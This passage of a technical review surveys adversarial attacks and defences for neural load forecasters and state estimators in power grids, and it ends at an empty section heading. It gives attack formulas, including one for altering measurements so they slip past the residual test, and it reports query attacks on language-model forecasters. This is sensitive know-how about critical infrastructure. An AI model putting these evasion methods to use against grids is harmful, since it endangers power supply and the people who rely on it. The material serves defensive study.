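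Standard verifiers check one output at a time and accept only neural networks as input, so Chevalier and colleagues wrote the smallest of all 68 safety margins as a few extra ReLU layers and attached them to the trained network. They did this with the identity min(p, q) = p − max(0, p − q). The same method would suit a state estimator, where the operator wants the worst voltage error over hundreds of nodes. They also derived a way to include power-balance equations in the bounds, but tested it only on a four-bus system.

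Su and Zhao (2024), in *Neural Network Certification Informed Power System Transient Stability Preventive Control*, report an average verification time of 0.196 seconds, short enough for use during operation. Their five-layer network predicts whether a simulated 500-bus transmission system will remain stable after a fault. They tested 1,000 random operating points, letting generation and loads vary by up to 5% and starting with the method that needed the least computation. A gradient attack found a variation that changed the classification in 63.4% of cases. Linear bounds proved that no change was possible in 29.7%, and splitting units proved it in another 6.5%. The remaining 0.4% were undecided.

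The difficulty of verification thus depends on the perturbation budget as well as the number of units. With very small perturbations, few units can switch, and Su and Zhao could settle almost every case with linear bounds. Near 10%, the gradient attack found a counterexample for most points. The slow calculations were for budgets between these two. A verifier that is fast for changes the size of instrument error may therefore be much slower for the larger changes that matter for security.

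Chevalier and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the best general verifiers could handle networks with tens of thousands of neurons. By contrast, *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) describes exact mixed-integer methods as typically restricted to moderately sized networks that have already been trained, and uses the faster bounds during training instead. Tool developers compare their programs every year on common hardware. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part in the 2025 round, which had 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems. The 2026 round again measured scalability and speed (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026).

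The power-system networks are smaller, with 1,000 units in the 300-bus dispatch network and 60 in the estimator for the 34-node feeder. Size is no longer the main barrier for an estimator of that kind. Load forecasters present a different difficulty. Many of them, including the model of Zhou and colleagues, are long short-term memory networks, and the four inequalities cannot represent their smooth units exactly. Su and Zhao note that recent branch-and-bound tools extend to such networks.

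## Attack experiments on load forecasts

Exact verification is still difficult for many load forecasting models, so most evidence about their robustness comes from attack experiments, which give only a lower bound on the harm an attacker could do.

### False temperatures

*Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Tan and Zhang, 2019) is an early and influential example. The attacker changes only the temperature forecasts, which utilities mostly get from outside services, and not the load history or calendar data. The attacker tries to push the load forecast as far up or down as possible without changing any temperature by more than a fixed number of degrees.

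Chen and colleagues used recorded hourly demand for all of Switzerland from January 2015 to May 2017, together with weather forecasts for the major cities. Demand ranged from 6,500 to 9,500 MW. They did not model a distribution network. They trained a feed-forward neural network, a simple recurrent network and a long short-term memory network to forecast demand.

One of their two black-box attacks estimates the slope for each temperature uᵢ from two queries:

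∂f/∂uᵢ ≈ [f(u + δeᵢ) − f(u − δeᵢ)] / (2δ),

where eᵢ is a vector with 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere, and δ is a small change. For example, suppose the forecast is 7,004 MW when one temperature is 0.1°F higher and 6,996 MW when it is 0.1°F lower. The slope is 8/0.2 = 40 MW per °F, so a lower temperature gives a lower forecast. The attacker then moves every temperature in steps of size α, as in the basic iterative method:

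uᵢ ← uᵢ − α·γ·sign(∂f/∂uᵢ).

Setting γ = 1 lowers the forecast, and γ = −1 raises it. The attacker brings the temperatures back within the limit only after the last step. Because the attack targets the forecast directly, the attacker doesn't need to guess the true future load, unlike in the later attack by Chao and colleagues on a few weather entries.

The other attack makes no queries and instead uses a surrogate that the attacker trains on historical data.

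With clean data, the mean absolute percentage error (the average gap between forecast and actual load, as a share of actual load) was 1.5 to 1.7%. When the attacker could change temperatures by up to 4°F (about 2.2°C), the surrogate attack raised the error to 9.0 to 12.7%, and the query attack raised it to 11.7 to 13.1%. For the simple recurrent network, the query attack did about as much damage as a white-box attack. A change of only 1°F moved some hourly forecasts by more than 500 MW. Chen and colleagues also fed the lowered forecasts into a simplified generator schedule, and supply fell short on 27 to 31% of the test days.

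The "black-box" experiments make assumptions that favor the attacker. The attacker knows which family of model the operator uses, and the surrogate is trained on the same dataset as its target. Chen and colleagues say that a smaller or different dataset could weaken the surrogate attack. The query attack avoids this problem, but it requires a forecasting service that the attacker can query.

Some of the reported error also reflects correct behaviour by the models. If Switzerland were 4°F colder, demand would change, and a good model's forecast should change too. An experimenter could separate this response from excess sensitivity by shifting all temperatures equally and comparing the resulting forecasts with those under attack. Chen and colleagues compare their attacks only with clean data, so the share of the error caused by a flaw in the models is unknown.

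### Missing weather data

An attacker can also distort a load forecast by blocking some of its input data. Xu and Teng (2023) call this an availability attack in *Availability Adversarial Attack and Countermeasures for Deep Learning-based Load Forecasting*, to distinguish it from an integrity attack, which falsifies data. They argue that blocking data takes less effort than falsifying it and looks less suspicious, since equipment failures also cause gaps.

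The forecaster is a small ReLU network with hidden layers of 40, 20 and 10 units. It was trained on four years of recorded hourly demand from a metropolitan area, again without a model of the power network. Its inputs are the date and time and six weather variables (air pressure, cloud cover, humidity, temperature, wind direction and wind speed). The attacker has white-box access and can block weather variables, but not the date and time, which the operator can easily check.

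What the model receives depends on how the operator fills the gap. If mᵢ = 1 means that variable i arrives and mᵢ = 0 means that it does not, the input becomes

u′ᵢ = mᵢuᵢ + (1 − mᵢ)cᵢ,

where cᵢ is the operator's replacement value. The attacker chooses the mᵢ that make f(u′) as large or as small as possible while blocking at most β variables. Xu and Teng write each ReLU as the four linear inequalities used in formal verification, so that a mixed-integer solver finds the best choice for every forecast. With six variables there are only 2⁶ = 64 combinations, and an attacker could simply try them all. The solver becomes useful when a model has dozens of inputs.

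They tested two replacement values, zero and the variable's average. Because they scaled the weather variables to run from 0 to 1, zero is an extreme value, and it distorted the forecasts more than the average did. Raising the limit β beyond three made little difference. In the case they examined in detail, with averages as replacements and an attacker trying to lower the forecast, the solver usually blocked three variables even when it could block all six. For some hours, no choice of variables lowered the forecast.

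Xu and Teng compared blocking data with an integrity attack that can change every weather variable by up to ε on the 0-to-1 scale. Blocking was about as effective at raising the forecast as falsifying data with ε = 0.1, and less effective than falsifying data with larger ε. Blocking all six variables, with averages as replacements, was more effective at lowering the forecast than falsification at every ε they tested.

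To counter the attack, they retrained the model on the sum of three losses, one for the clean inputs, one for the blocked inputs that raise the forecast most and one for those that lower it most. This generally cut the deviations under attack by more than half, but it raised the clean test error from 6.07% to 6.95% with zeros as replacements, or to 6.88% with averages. Each pass through the training data took 1.7 minutes with parallel computing, so the 150 passes took a little over four hours.

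Unlike a false temperature, a missing one is visible to the operator, who can switch to another weather service or reuse the previous forecast. Either substitute would probably be closer to the true temperature than zero or a long-run average. The results therefore apply to forecasting systems that automatically fill gaps with such crude values.

### Pretrained forecasting models

The models discussed so far learned from the history of the load they predict. A time-series foundation model is trained once on many series from different fields, and can then forecast a new series from its recent values without local training. This suits utilities with thousands of feeders. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Time Series Foundation Models for Electrical Load Forecasting* (2026) cites an evaluation in which one such model, Chronos-2, performed strongly at times of high demand, including on individual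 low-voltage feeders.

*Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty* (Kaljevic, Arzola and Zhang, 2026) compared four pretrained models with four trained from scratch on three recorded load datasets. Chronos-2 was the most accurate when its covariates (accompanying inputs such as weather forecasts) were known or well predicted. Its accuracy fell as they became noisier, and under severe noise TimesNet, a model trained from scratch, held up better. The study tested noise rather than attacks, but the noise affected the same kind of input that Chen and colleagues falsified.

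Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, attacked six pretrained models on eight recorded datasets. Three concern energy: 370 electricity series, 137 solar series and readings from electricity transformers. The others cover road traffic, cloud computing, weather, births and sales. Each model received 128 past values of one series and no weather inputs, and the attacker altered some of these values.

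The attacker's budget limits the fraction r of past values that may be changed, by default the most recent ones, and limits each change to ε times the variance of the series. Zhang and colleagues averaged their results over values of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 for both r and ε. The second limit is awkward because variance has squared units, so the same series would allow a relatively larger change if it were recorded in watts instead of kilowatts. If each series is first scaled to a variance of 1, the limit ranges from a quarter of a standard deviation to a full one, which is large for a meter reading.

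The white-box attack was projected gradient descent with 300 steps. The main black-box attack tries a random pattern of changes, keeps it if the error grows, tries the opposite pattern if it does not, and moves on to another pattern. Zhang and colleagues report the increase in error divided by the clean error, so 1 means that the error doubled. For the electricity series the results were:

| Model | Clean error (share of load) | White-box increase | Black-box increase |
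|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 27% | 27.25 | 1.45 |
| Moirai | 27% | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| TimeMoE | 28% | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| UniTS | 28% | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Chronos | 28% | not tested | 0.05 |
| TabPFN-TS | 34% | not tested | 0.53 |

The white-box figure for TimesFM corresponds to an average error of more than seven times the load, and no operator would act on such a forecast. The black-box figure corresponds to an error of roughly two-thirds of the load, which is still easy to notice. An attacker who wanted to stay unnoticed would aim for a smaller error, and these averages do not show how much they could achieve with a small, plausible change.

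The black-box attack did twice as much damage to TimeMoE as the white-box attack, despite using less information. A white-box attacker could always run the black-box method, so the lower figure reflects a failed attack rather than a robust model. Zhang and colleagues suspect that TimeMoE's design, which routes each input to a few of many sub-networks, disrupts the gradient. Adaptive testing is meant to expose this kind of false robustness. Chronos and TabPFN-TS sort values into discrete bins, so the standard gradient attack does not apply to them, and the study does not establish their white-box robustness. It also used a small version of the original Chronos, so its results do not carry over to Chronos-2.

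UniTS has the best record against these attacks. On the solar and transformer data, its error rose by 34% and 58% under the white-box attack and by 6% under the black-box attack. Zhang and colleagues attribute this robustness to pretraining on several tasks at once, but they take that explanation from earlier research and did not test it separately.

Further tests varied one condition at a time. Forecasts were most sensitive to changes in the values just before the forecast period. Extending the input from 128 to 512 values improved accuracy without an attack, but made the error under a white-box attack more than seven times as large when the attacker could alter half of the input values. Larger models were usually more vulnerable to white-box attacks, although the smaller TimesFM was more vulnerable than the larger one. Model size had no consistent effect on vulnerability to black-box attacks.

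In a targeted version, the attacker tried to move the forecast towards a chosen curve. On average across all eight datasets, a white-box attack that aimed to halve TimesFM's forecast moved it 70% of the way to the target, and a black-box attack moved it 61% of the way. The same attacks moved UniTS's forecast away from the target. Scaling or tilting the whole forecast was easier than changing a few hours of it. This is the more worrying result for a utility, because a load forecast that is uniformly too low keeps its familiar daily shape.

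### Language models as forecasters

Some researchers use general language models to forecast by writing past values as text and letting the model continue the sequence. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting*, attacked such systems using only queries. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, LLaMa 2 and Mistral, which newer models have since replaced. They also tested Time-LLM (which adapts a language model to time series), TimeGPT (a commercial model pretrained on time series) and two conventional models trained on each dataset.

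The attacker wants the forecast to resemble random noise. The method adds a small random change to all 96 past values, checks whether the forecast moves closer to the noise, and uses the result to choose a direction. The final alteration moves each value by 2% of the dataset's mean. Since one probe yields only one number, a single application of the formula can only choose between a random pattern and the same pattern with its signs reversed. The attack therefore needs few queries but is weak, and an attacker who made more queries would probably do better.

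Only two of the five datasets, ETTh1 and ETTh2, concern electricity. Both hold hourly power and temperature readings from electrical transformers. On ETTh1, the attack raised GPT-4's mean absolute error from 0.202 to 0.232, an increase of 15%, while random noise of the same size raised it by 5%. On ETTh2, the attack raised the error by 22% and the noise raised it by 13%.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues conclude that forecasters based on large models are generally less robust than conventional ones. The electricity results support this for GPT-4 but not clearly for TimeGPT. TimeGPT's error rose by 3% on ETTh1 and 5% on ETTh2, while the errors of the two conventional models rose by 2 to 5%. The larger gaps between the two types of model came from other data, such as exchange rates. The researchers suggest filtering the inputs as a defence, because retraining a large pretrained model against attacks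 would cost too much.

### Falsified load histories

The damage from a poisoning attack lasts until someone cleans the training data and retrains the model. *Data Poisoning* (Agah, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on power grids and finds far less work on poisoning than on evasion. It attributes this gap to a common assumption that training is secure. One poisoning study it covers is a 2019 experiment by Liang, He and Chen, who altered the training loads, the training temperatures or both. All three attacks distorted the forecasts even with detectors in place.

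In the best-known benchmark, Luo, Hong and Fang (2018) compared four forecasting models fitted to falsified load histories. According to Xu and Teng's summary, such attacks easily made all four fail, even though the alterations were not designed for any particular model. Random falsification is a mild test, so failing it is strong evidence of weakness.

Luo, Hong and Fang followed the benchmark with robust regression, which limits the influence of extreme values on the fitted model. Ordinary least squares gives each past hour a loss of r²/2, where r is the gap between the recorded and the fitted load, so a few badly falsified hours can outweigh thousands of unaltered ones.

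A recent method of this type comes from Song and Wang (2025), in *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ0 Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection*. Their model allows each hour a correction z for possible falsification and minimises the sum over all hours of

½(r − z)² + δ|z|/|r|,

where δ is a constant that the user sets. The first term rewards a correction that explains the gap, and the second charges for using one. For a gap no larger than √δ, the best correction is zero and the cost is r²/2, as in least squares. For a larger gap, the best correction is z = r − δ/r, and substituting it gives a cost of

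δ − δ²/(2r²),

which never exceeds δ. With δ = 100, a gap of 20 costs 87.5 and a gap of 100 costs 99.5. Under least squares the same gaps cost 200 and 5,000. Once an hour is clearly out of line, falsifying it further gains the attacker almost nothing.

Song and Wang tested a two-stage version on recorded state and regional loads from a New England transmission operator, covering eight zones and two totals. They trained the model on 2013 and 2014, tested it on 2015 and falsified up to 80% of the historical loads by random percentages, either all upwards or all downwards. With clean data, the model's error was about 4%, almost the same as that of a standard linear benchmark. They report that the model was substantially more robust than the benchmark under attack.

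A method can work when most of the data are false only if the false values are inconsistent with each other. Random percentages guarantee this, because the falsified hours scatter while the unaltered ones follow a common pattern. If an attacker instead raised 60% of the history by exactly 20%, the falsified hours would form a consistent majority, and any method that looks for the pattern shared by most hours would reject the unaltered 40%. Robust regression therefore protects well against scattered errors but only weakly against coordinated ones, a limitation it shares with the residual test.

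### Malicious participants in federated training

Load histories reveal when people are at home, so some researchers propose federated learning, in which households keep their data. A control centre sends a shared model to every household. Each household uses its own data to compute a change to the model's weights and returns this update. The centre combines the updates, sends out the new model and repeats. Because the centre never sees the data, it cannot check whether an update comes from genuine readings.

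Averaging is the simplest way to combine updates, but it gives any single participant unlimited influence. If nine participants send a change of +1 to a weight and a tenth sends −100, the average is −9.1 and the weight moves in the wrong direction.

*A Secure Federated Learning Framework for Residential Short Term Load Forecasting* (Husnoo, Anwar and colleagues, 2022) tested a rule that removes this influence. Each participant sends only the sign of each weight change, +1 or −1, and the centre follows the majority. In the example above, the vote is nine to one and the weight moves in the right direction. Participants also add noise to the signs and encrypt them to protect privacy.

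The study used half-hourly readings from 300 customers of Ausgrid, an Australian distribution company, recorded between July 2012 and June 2013. It is one of the few attack studies to use recorded data from distribution customers, although it has no network model. The training data came from 210 of the customers and were divided among ten participants, so each participant represents a group of households. The attacker controls some participants, knows the model and the training method, and corrupts either the participants' local data or their updates.

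Without an attack, averaging and voting both had an error of 9.7%. With one malicious participant in ten, the error was 18 to 20% for averaging and about 10% for voting. With three in ten, it was 39 to 42% for averaging and 14 to 17% for voting.

Several features of the experiment favour voting. Husnoo and colleagues shuffled the data and gave every participant an equal share, so the honest participants resembled each other more than real households do and tended to agree. If the seven honest participants split five to two on a weight, three malicious ones can turn the vote into a tie. The theoretical guarantee requires fewer than a quarter of participants to be malicious, so the tests with three or four in ten fall outside it. The attacks may not have been the strongest available. Participants who colluded did less damage to averaging than participants who acted separately, with an error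 of 34% when three in ten were malicious, although a well-designed coordinated attack should do at least as well as a separate one.

Other aggregation rules use the full updates but discard any that look unusual. Krum measures how far each update lies from its nearest neighbours and selects the one with the smallest total distance. Bulyan applies Krum repeatedly to pick a group of updates, then averages each weight's changes after removing the extremes. Another rule takes the median of the proposed changes for each weight. Husnoo and colleagues describe these rules but compare voting only with averaging, so their results do not show which defence is best. Agah and colleagues mention a 2022 study of federated load forecasting that uses spectral clustering to group similar updates and find the poisoned ones.

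All these rules treat unusual updates as suspicious. A household with a new heat pump or a night-shift worker also sends unusual updates, and a rule that discards them makes the forecast worse for that household. Excluding attackers without excluding honest participants becomes harder as customers become more varied.

### Comparing the results

The studies differ in almost everything that affects an error figure.

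| Study | Recorded data | Attacker's access | Size of change | Measure of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | National demand | Queries, or the training data | Up to 4°F per temperature | Error against actual load |
| Xu and Teng | Metropolitan demand | White-box | Up to six missing weather variables | Shift from the clean forecast |
| Zhang and colleagues | Electricity, solar and transformer series, among others | White-box, or queries | Up to the variance of the series | Increase divided by clean error |
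| Liu, Jiang and colleagues | Transformer readings, among others | Queries | 2% of the dataset's mean | Mean absolute error |
| Song and Wang | State and regional demand | Training loads | Up to 80% of past hours | Error against actual load |
| Husnoo and colleagues | Distribution customers | Some participants, with knowledge of the model | Up to 40% of participants | Error against actual load |

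The ranking of attacks by harm can depend on whether the increase in error is measured in percentage points or relative to the clean error. Chen and colleagues' query attack on temperature raised the error of the long short-term memory network from 1.51% to 11.87%, or about 10 percentage points. The worst attack on federated averaging raised the error from 9.7% to 42.2%, or more than 32 points, so it looks three times as harmful. Zhang and colleagues divide the increase by the clean error. By that measure, the increases are 6.9 and 3.4, and the temperature attack looks twice as harmful.

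The clean errors differ mainly because of the size of the load, since individual habits average out over a country but not over a few households. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) reports a clean error between the two, 6.53% for a single electricity customer forecast 12 hours ahead. A feeder serves more than one household but far fewer than all of Switzerland, so neither the clean error nor the increase under attack at either extreme applies to it.

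There is no common scale for comparing a 4°F change in temperature, three missing weather variables, and one dishonest participant in ten. Even the same percentage change in load has different effects at different inputs, because a forecaster may rely heavily on the last reading and hardly at all on one from the previous week. To rank two attacks, an experimenter would have to run both on the same model and data, limit each to what one intruder could plausibly alter, and measure both forecast errors against the actual load.

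## Attack experiments on learned state estimators

An attack on a state estimator has to move the estimate while keeping the altered readings consistent enough to pass the residual test. Afrin and Ardakanian measured both effects on a simulated distribution network and then examined how the resulting errors affected a voltage controller.

### A black-box attack on a 33-bus feeder

Their network has two levels. The upper level is the 33-bus feeder, and every bus except the first supplies a copy of a standard European low-voltage network with 55 single-phase loads. The estimator covers only the upper level. It receives voltage readings from six phasor measurement units and the real and reactive power of each low-voltage network, summed from smart-meter readings. One phasor unit is at the substation, one is halfway along the longest line and four are at the ends of lines.

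The estimator under attack uses three 13-layer residual networks, which are neural networks where each block of layers adds a correction to its input. Each network estimates all the unknown voltages, and a linear regression combines their estimates. Afrin and Ardakanian chose this design because it had outperformed other learned estimators and because earlier research had found such combinations harder to attack. They trained it on the first half of every month of a simulated year and tested it on three later days from each month. Sampling every 15 minutes gave 3,456 test samples.

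The attacker does not know the design of the estimator and trains a surrogate on 12 other days of each month. In the main experiments, the surrogate is a convolutional network. The attacker applies the fast gradient sign method once, using the surrogate's gradient, and feeds the altered measurements to the real estimator.

### Leaving low-variance measurements unchanged

The plain method changes all 210 entries of the measurement vector by the same amount ε. The residual test here divides each entry's squared residual by that entry's daily variance. Reactive power varied little in the household data, so even a small change to a reactive-power entry adds a lot to J.

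The improved attack, which Afrin and Ardakanian call Sneaky-FGSM, skips these entries:

uᵢ′ = uᵢ + ε · sᵢ · sign(∂ℓ/∂uᵢ),

where sᵢ is 0 if the daily variance of entry i is below 1, and 1 otherwise. The attacker can estimate the variances from the previous day's readings.

An invented example shows why this helps. Suppose the 96 reactive-power entries each have a variance of 0.05, the 96 real-power entries each have a variance of 20, and the estimated readings do not change. With ε = 0.11, the reactive entries add 96 × 0.11²/0.05, or about 23, to J, which is below the alarm threshold of 65.17. With ε = 0.3, they add about 173 and set off the alarm. The real-power entries add only 0.4 at ε = 0.3, so an attacker who alters only those entries can make much larger changes.

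In the experiment, at least 95% of the altered samples passed the test at ε = 0.11 for the plain attack and ε = 0.3 for the selective attack. The operator had set the test to a 5% false-alarm rate, so at these values neither attack would raise more alarms than the operator expects from clean data. Above ε = 0.7, the selective attack lost its advantage over the plain one.

This experiment's test is lenient, however, because it is scaled to each quantity's daily variation, which is usually much larger than the measurement error. That scale may be reasonable for pseudo-measurements, which are inaccurate anyway, but it is far too loose for phasor measurement units. The 95% pass rate might be lower if the test were scaled to instrument error.

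### Damage to the estimates, and transfer to other estimators

The root-mean-square error of the stacked estimator rose from about 0.00003 on clean data to 0.12 under the plain attack and 0.22 under the selective one. These figures combine voltage magnitudes with phase angles, so they are hard to interpret physically. A more useful measure is how often the estimate correctly shows whether a voltage is within 5% of its nominal value.

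Afrin and Ardakanian checked this at the 27 buses without phasor units, a total of 93,312 cases. The true voltage was outside the band in a quarter of them, because the network did not yet have a voltage regulator. With clean data, the estimator classified almost every case correctly. Under the plain attack, it missed 8% of the real violations and reported false violations in 24% of the acceptable cases. The selective attack raised these figures to 33% and 27% and reduced overall accuracy to 71%, below the 75% an operator would achieve by assuming that no voltage is ever out of range.

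To test transfer, they attacked two more estimators using four surrogates, one for each combination of two network designs and two activation functions. One estimator is a convolutional network. The other finds the past measurements nearest to the present ones and fits a regression to them, without using a neural network. The table gives the range of results across the black-box attacks.

| Estimator | Clean error | Error, plain attack | Error, selective attack | Cases classified correctly, selective attack |
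|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked residual networks | 0.00003 | 0.12–0.31 | 0.22–0.70 | 36–71% |
| Convolutional network | 0.003 | 0.03–0.04 | 0.04–0.05 | 71–75% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.0008 | 0.03–0.11 | 0.09–0.23 | 31–72% |

Among the three estimators, the lower the error on clean data, the higher the error was under attack. Three estimators are too few to establish a rule, but a utility that chose among them by accuracy on clean data would have picked the one with the highest error under these attacks.

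Larger errors did not always lower classification accuracy more. A white-box attack on the stacked estimator produced the largest error, 1.02, but the estimator still classified 40% of cases correctly, compared with 36% under the most damaging black-box attack. This can happen because an estimate far from the true value can still fall on the correct side of the voltage limit.

Afrin and Ardakanian chose the two values of ε for one surrogate-estimator pair and used them for all the others, so the 95% pass rate may not apply to the whole table.

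### One day of voltage control

The control experiment added a transformer with a tap changer between buses 5 and 6. The controller changed the tap whenever the estimated voltage at bus 6 left the permitted band. If the residual test raised an alarm, the controller used the last estimate that had passed.

Without an attack, the controller corrected one low voltage at 6:45 a.m. and made no unnecessary tap changes. In the other two runs, the attack began half an hour later. Over the day, the plain attack caused 13 unnecessary tap changes and no voltage violations, while the selective attack caused 74 unnecessary tap changes and 23 violations. Unnecessary tap changes wear out the switch even when the voltage stays within its band.

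A later set of runs shows how uncertain these counts are. The master's thesis *On Adversarial Robustness of Data-Driven State Estimation Techniques* (Afrin, 2023) repeated the one-day test with more surrogates and a required pass rate of 90%. For the same estimator and the same type of surrogate, the plain attack caused 4 unnecessary tap changes and no violations, and the selective attack caused 11 unnecessary tap changes and 5 violations. Attacks using two other surrogates caused 96 unnecessary tap changes, equal to the number of 15-minute steps in the day, but no violations.

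In all eight pairs of estimator and surrogate, the selective attack caused at least as many unnecessary tap changes and violations as the plain one. The evidence that the selective attack is more harmful is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular count. Afrin attributes the variation in counts to the lack of a target, because the attack makes the estimate wrong without controlling whether it is too high or too low.

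The thesis also describes a targeted version. The attacker picks a false state x′ in which the voltages are 3 to 4% above nominal, and moves the measurements so that the estimate approaches it:

u′ = u − ε · sign(∇ᵤ ℓ(θ, u, x′)).

The minus sign makes the attack reduce the distance to x′ instead of increasing the distance from the truth. With ε = 0.08, most of the estimated voltages rose. The controller lowered the tap several times to correct overvoltages that did not exist, which left the real voltage persistently too low. This attack requires the estimator's own weights, because the targeted changes did not transfer from a surrogate.

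### A detector based on sensitivity

Afrin adapted a detection method from image recognition as a defence. The detector sets one measurement at a time to zero and records how much each estimated quantity changes. It then computes the interquartile range of these changes (the spread of the middle half). This range tends to be larger for altered samples than for clean ones, and a simple classifier uses it to separate them.

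The results use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, the probability that a randomly chosen altered sample scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The detector scored at least 0.999 against the plain and targeted attacks, and between 0.889 and 0.999 against the selective attack. A neural-network classifier trained on the same altered samples scored 0.687 to 0.999 against the selective attack. A third method, which compares the latest changes in the readings with past changes, scored 0.508 to 0.859.

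Afrin trained the detector on the plain attack with a single surrogate, so its performance against the other attacks shows some ability to generalise. However, none of these attacks was adaptive, and an attacker who knew about the detector could look for changes that keep the spread small. Even a 1% false alarm rate would mean about one false alarm a day on a feeder with a new estimate every 15 minutes.

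### Limited access and full knowledge

Access to every measurement is a strong assumption in these black-box experiments. The formula also requires the correct state at the time of the attack, which the attacker would have to take from the estimator's output. Afrin and Ardakanian place the attacker in the utility's data centre, as an insider or an intruder. Someone in that position might be able to falsify the estimates directly, so the main advantage of altering the measurements is concealment. Afrin and Ardakanian leave for future work the more informative case of an attacker who controls only a few instruments.

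Other research relaxes parts of this assumption. In *DeeBBAA* (2023), an attack on a conventional estimator, the attacker trains the surrogate only on past power measurements and state estimates from one region of the network. The attacker therefore has to read less data, but must still obtain the past estimates.

Liu and Shu (2019), in *Adversarial False Data Injection Attack against Nonlinear AC State Estimation with ANN*, limit the number of meters instead, but give the attacker full knowledge of the grid, the neural network and the alarm threshold. They trained estimators for simulated transmission systems with 9, 14 and 30 buses. Their attacker looks for the alteration a that solves

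maximise maxⱼ |φⱼ(z + a) − φⱼ(z)|,

where φⱼ is the estimated phase angle at bus j. The altered readings must pass the residual test, at most L of them may change, and each change has its own limit.

The sign method cannot determine which meters to alter, so Liu and Shu used differential evolution, which maintains a population of candidate alterations. Each candidate lists some meters and the change to each one. The algorithm creates new candidates by combining existing ones and keeps those that do better. A candidate that passes the residual test always ranks above one that fails it.

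The attack succeeded in about 80% of cases when it altered readings from 10% of the meters by up to 10%. On the 14-bus system, it succeeded every time, even when it altered readings from only 5% of the meters by up to 2%. Finding an alteration took less than three seconds on an ordinary computer.

These success rates depend on a low threshold. Liu and Shu count an attack as successful if it causes an error of more than 1% in a voltage magnitude or 5% in a phase angle. If the true angle is 2 degrees, an error of just over 0.1 degrees is enough, and an error that small might not change any operating decision.

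One result also shows that the search was incomplete. On the 30-bus system, altering 20% of the meters did less damage than altering 10%. An attacker who can alter more meters can always leave the extra ones unchanged, so the true worst case cannot become milder. Liu and Shu suggest that the larger search needed more attempts. They describe their white-box setting as giving an upper bound on the impact of an attack, but an incomplete search gives only a lower bound on what a white-box attacker could achieve.

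With the set of meters fixed in advance, differential evolution also did more damage than a gradient-based search. A model that withstands a gradient attack may therefore still fail against a different search method. In *A CGAN-based adversarial attack method for data-driven state estimation*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead train a generative network to produce the alterations. Once trained, such a network can produce a new alteration without a fresh search.

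### Why random noise is a weak test

Papers on new estimators often report robustness without testing an optimised attack. For example, *Robust and Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Power Systems State Estimation* (Yaniv, Golinski and Goebel, 2026) varies the network layout and the share of instrumented points in its tests on distribution networks. These tests are useful for assessing reliability, but they do not simulate an attacker.

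*Learning a Generalized Model for Substation Level Voltage Estimation in Distribution Networks* (Za'ter and Hodge, 2025) includes a simulated cyberattack on a graph neural network, which estimates voltages by passing information between neighbouring points along the lines of the power network. Za'ter and Hodge tested the estimator on detailed synthetic models of distribution networks in the San Francisco Bay Area, with voltage readings at 1 to 80% of the points. The simulated attack adds random noise and a constant bias to at most 6% of the measurements, chosen at random. The attacker uses no information about the model.

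All four estimators in the comparison became less accurate, and the graph network kept the lowest error. The two estimators that use physical equations lost less accuracy than the two that learn only from data. Za'ter and Hodge suggest that the equations help reject inconsistent measurements. An attacker who coordinates the changes can avoid that inconsistency, as the proofs for the residual test show, so the equations would help reject far fewer of the altered measurements.

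A calculation shows how far a random test can fall short of the worst case. For small changes in the measurements, the estimated voltage at one bus changes by the sum of gᵢaᵢ, where aᵢ is the change to measurement i and gᵢ is the estimate's sensitivity to it. Suppose 60 of 1,000 measurements have a sensitivity of 10 and the rest have a sensitivity of 1. The attacker may change any 60 measurements by ε.

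An attacker who picks the 60 sensitive measurements and chooses the signs so that every change pushes the estimate in the same direction moves it by 600ε. A random choice of measurements and signs typically moves it by about 20ε, because it includes only three or four of the sensitive measurements and most of the changes cancel out. Repeating the random test is very unlikely to find the 600ε attack. Even if every trial picked the right 60 measurements, all the signs would push the estimate in a given direction only about once in 10¹⁸ trials.

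Za'ter and Hodge also average the error over all the buses of a substation, which can hide a large error at a single bus whose estimate a tap changer may depend on. They rightly describe their test as an "upper bound" on resilience to attack, because a deliberate attack of the same size can do at least as much damage.

Parker (2026), in *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model*, measured the gap between ordinary and optimised inputs on a related task. The model, which has about 7.5 million adjustable weights, predicts the solution of the power-flow equations for a simulated 14-bus transmission system. It is also a graph network that computes voltages, though it is not a state estimator. With full access to the model, Parker searched for permitted inputs that maximise the difference between its prediction and the exact solution. The exact solution changes with the input,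 so this difference is model error rather than a correct response to altered data.

On 48,600 training points, the mean squared error averaged 0.0003 and never exceeded 0.0004. On 87 optimised points, it averaged 0.7, more than 2,000 times as much, and reached 5.7. In a second experiment, Parker looked for the smallest change to a training point that would make the model predict an acceptable voltage when the true voltage was below the limit by at least 4% of nominal. Most solutions altered only one or two inputs, and in one case a 4% change in the voltage at a single bus was enough.

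Many of these points lie near the lower voltage limit, and Parker suggests adding more such points to the training data. The search held all loads fixed and used a solver that finds only local optima, so larger errors may exist.

In *Learning Without Adversarial Training*, Falas, Asprou and colleagues (2026) distinguish optimised attacks from random noise and outliers. They tested a physics-informed state estimator on a simulated 118-bus transmission system. Their attacker knows the grid model and looks for the false state furthest from the true one, subject to several constraints. The mismatch in the power equations at each bus must stay within 95% of the largest value seen in normal operation. The power flows across the edge of the attacked area and the total power within it must stay nearly unchanged.

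This is a much harder test than random noise because the false data describe a plausible state of the grid. But the attacker maximises the distance between the false and true states rather than the neural network's error, so the attack does not search for weaknesses specific to that network, whereas a gradient attack under the same constraints would.

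## Experiments with training models to resist attack

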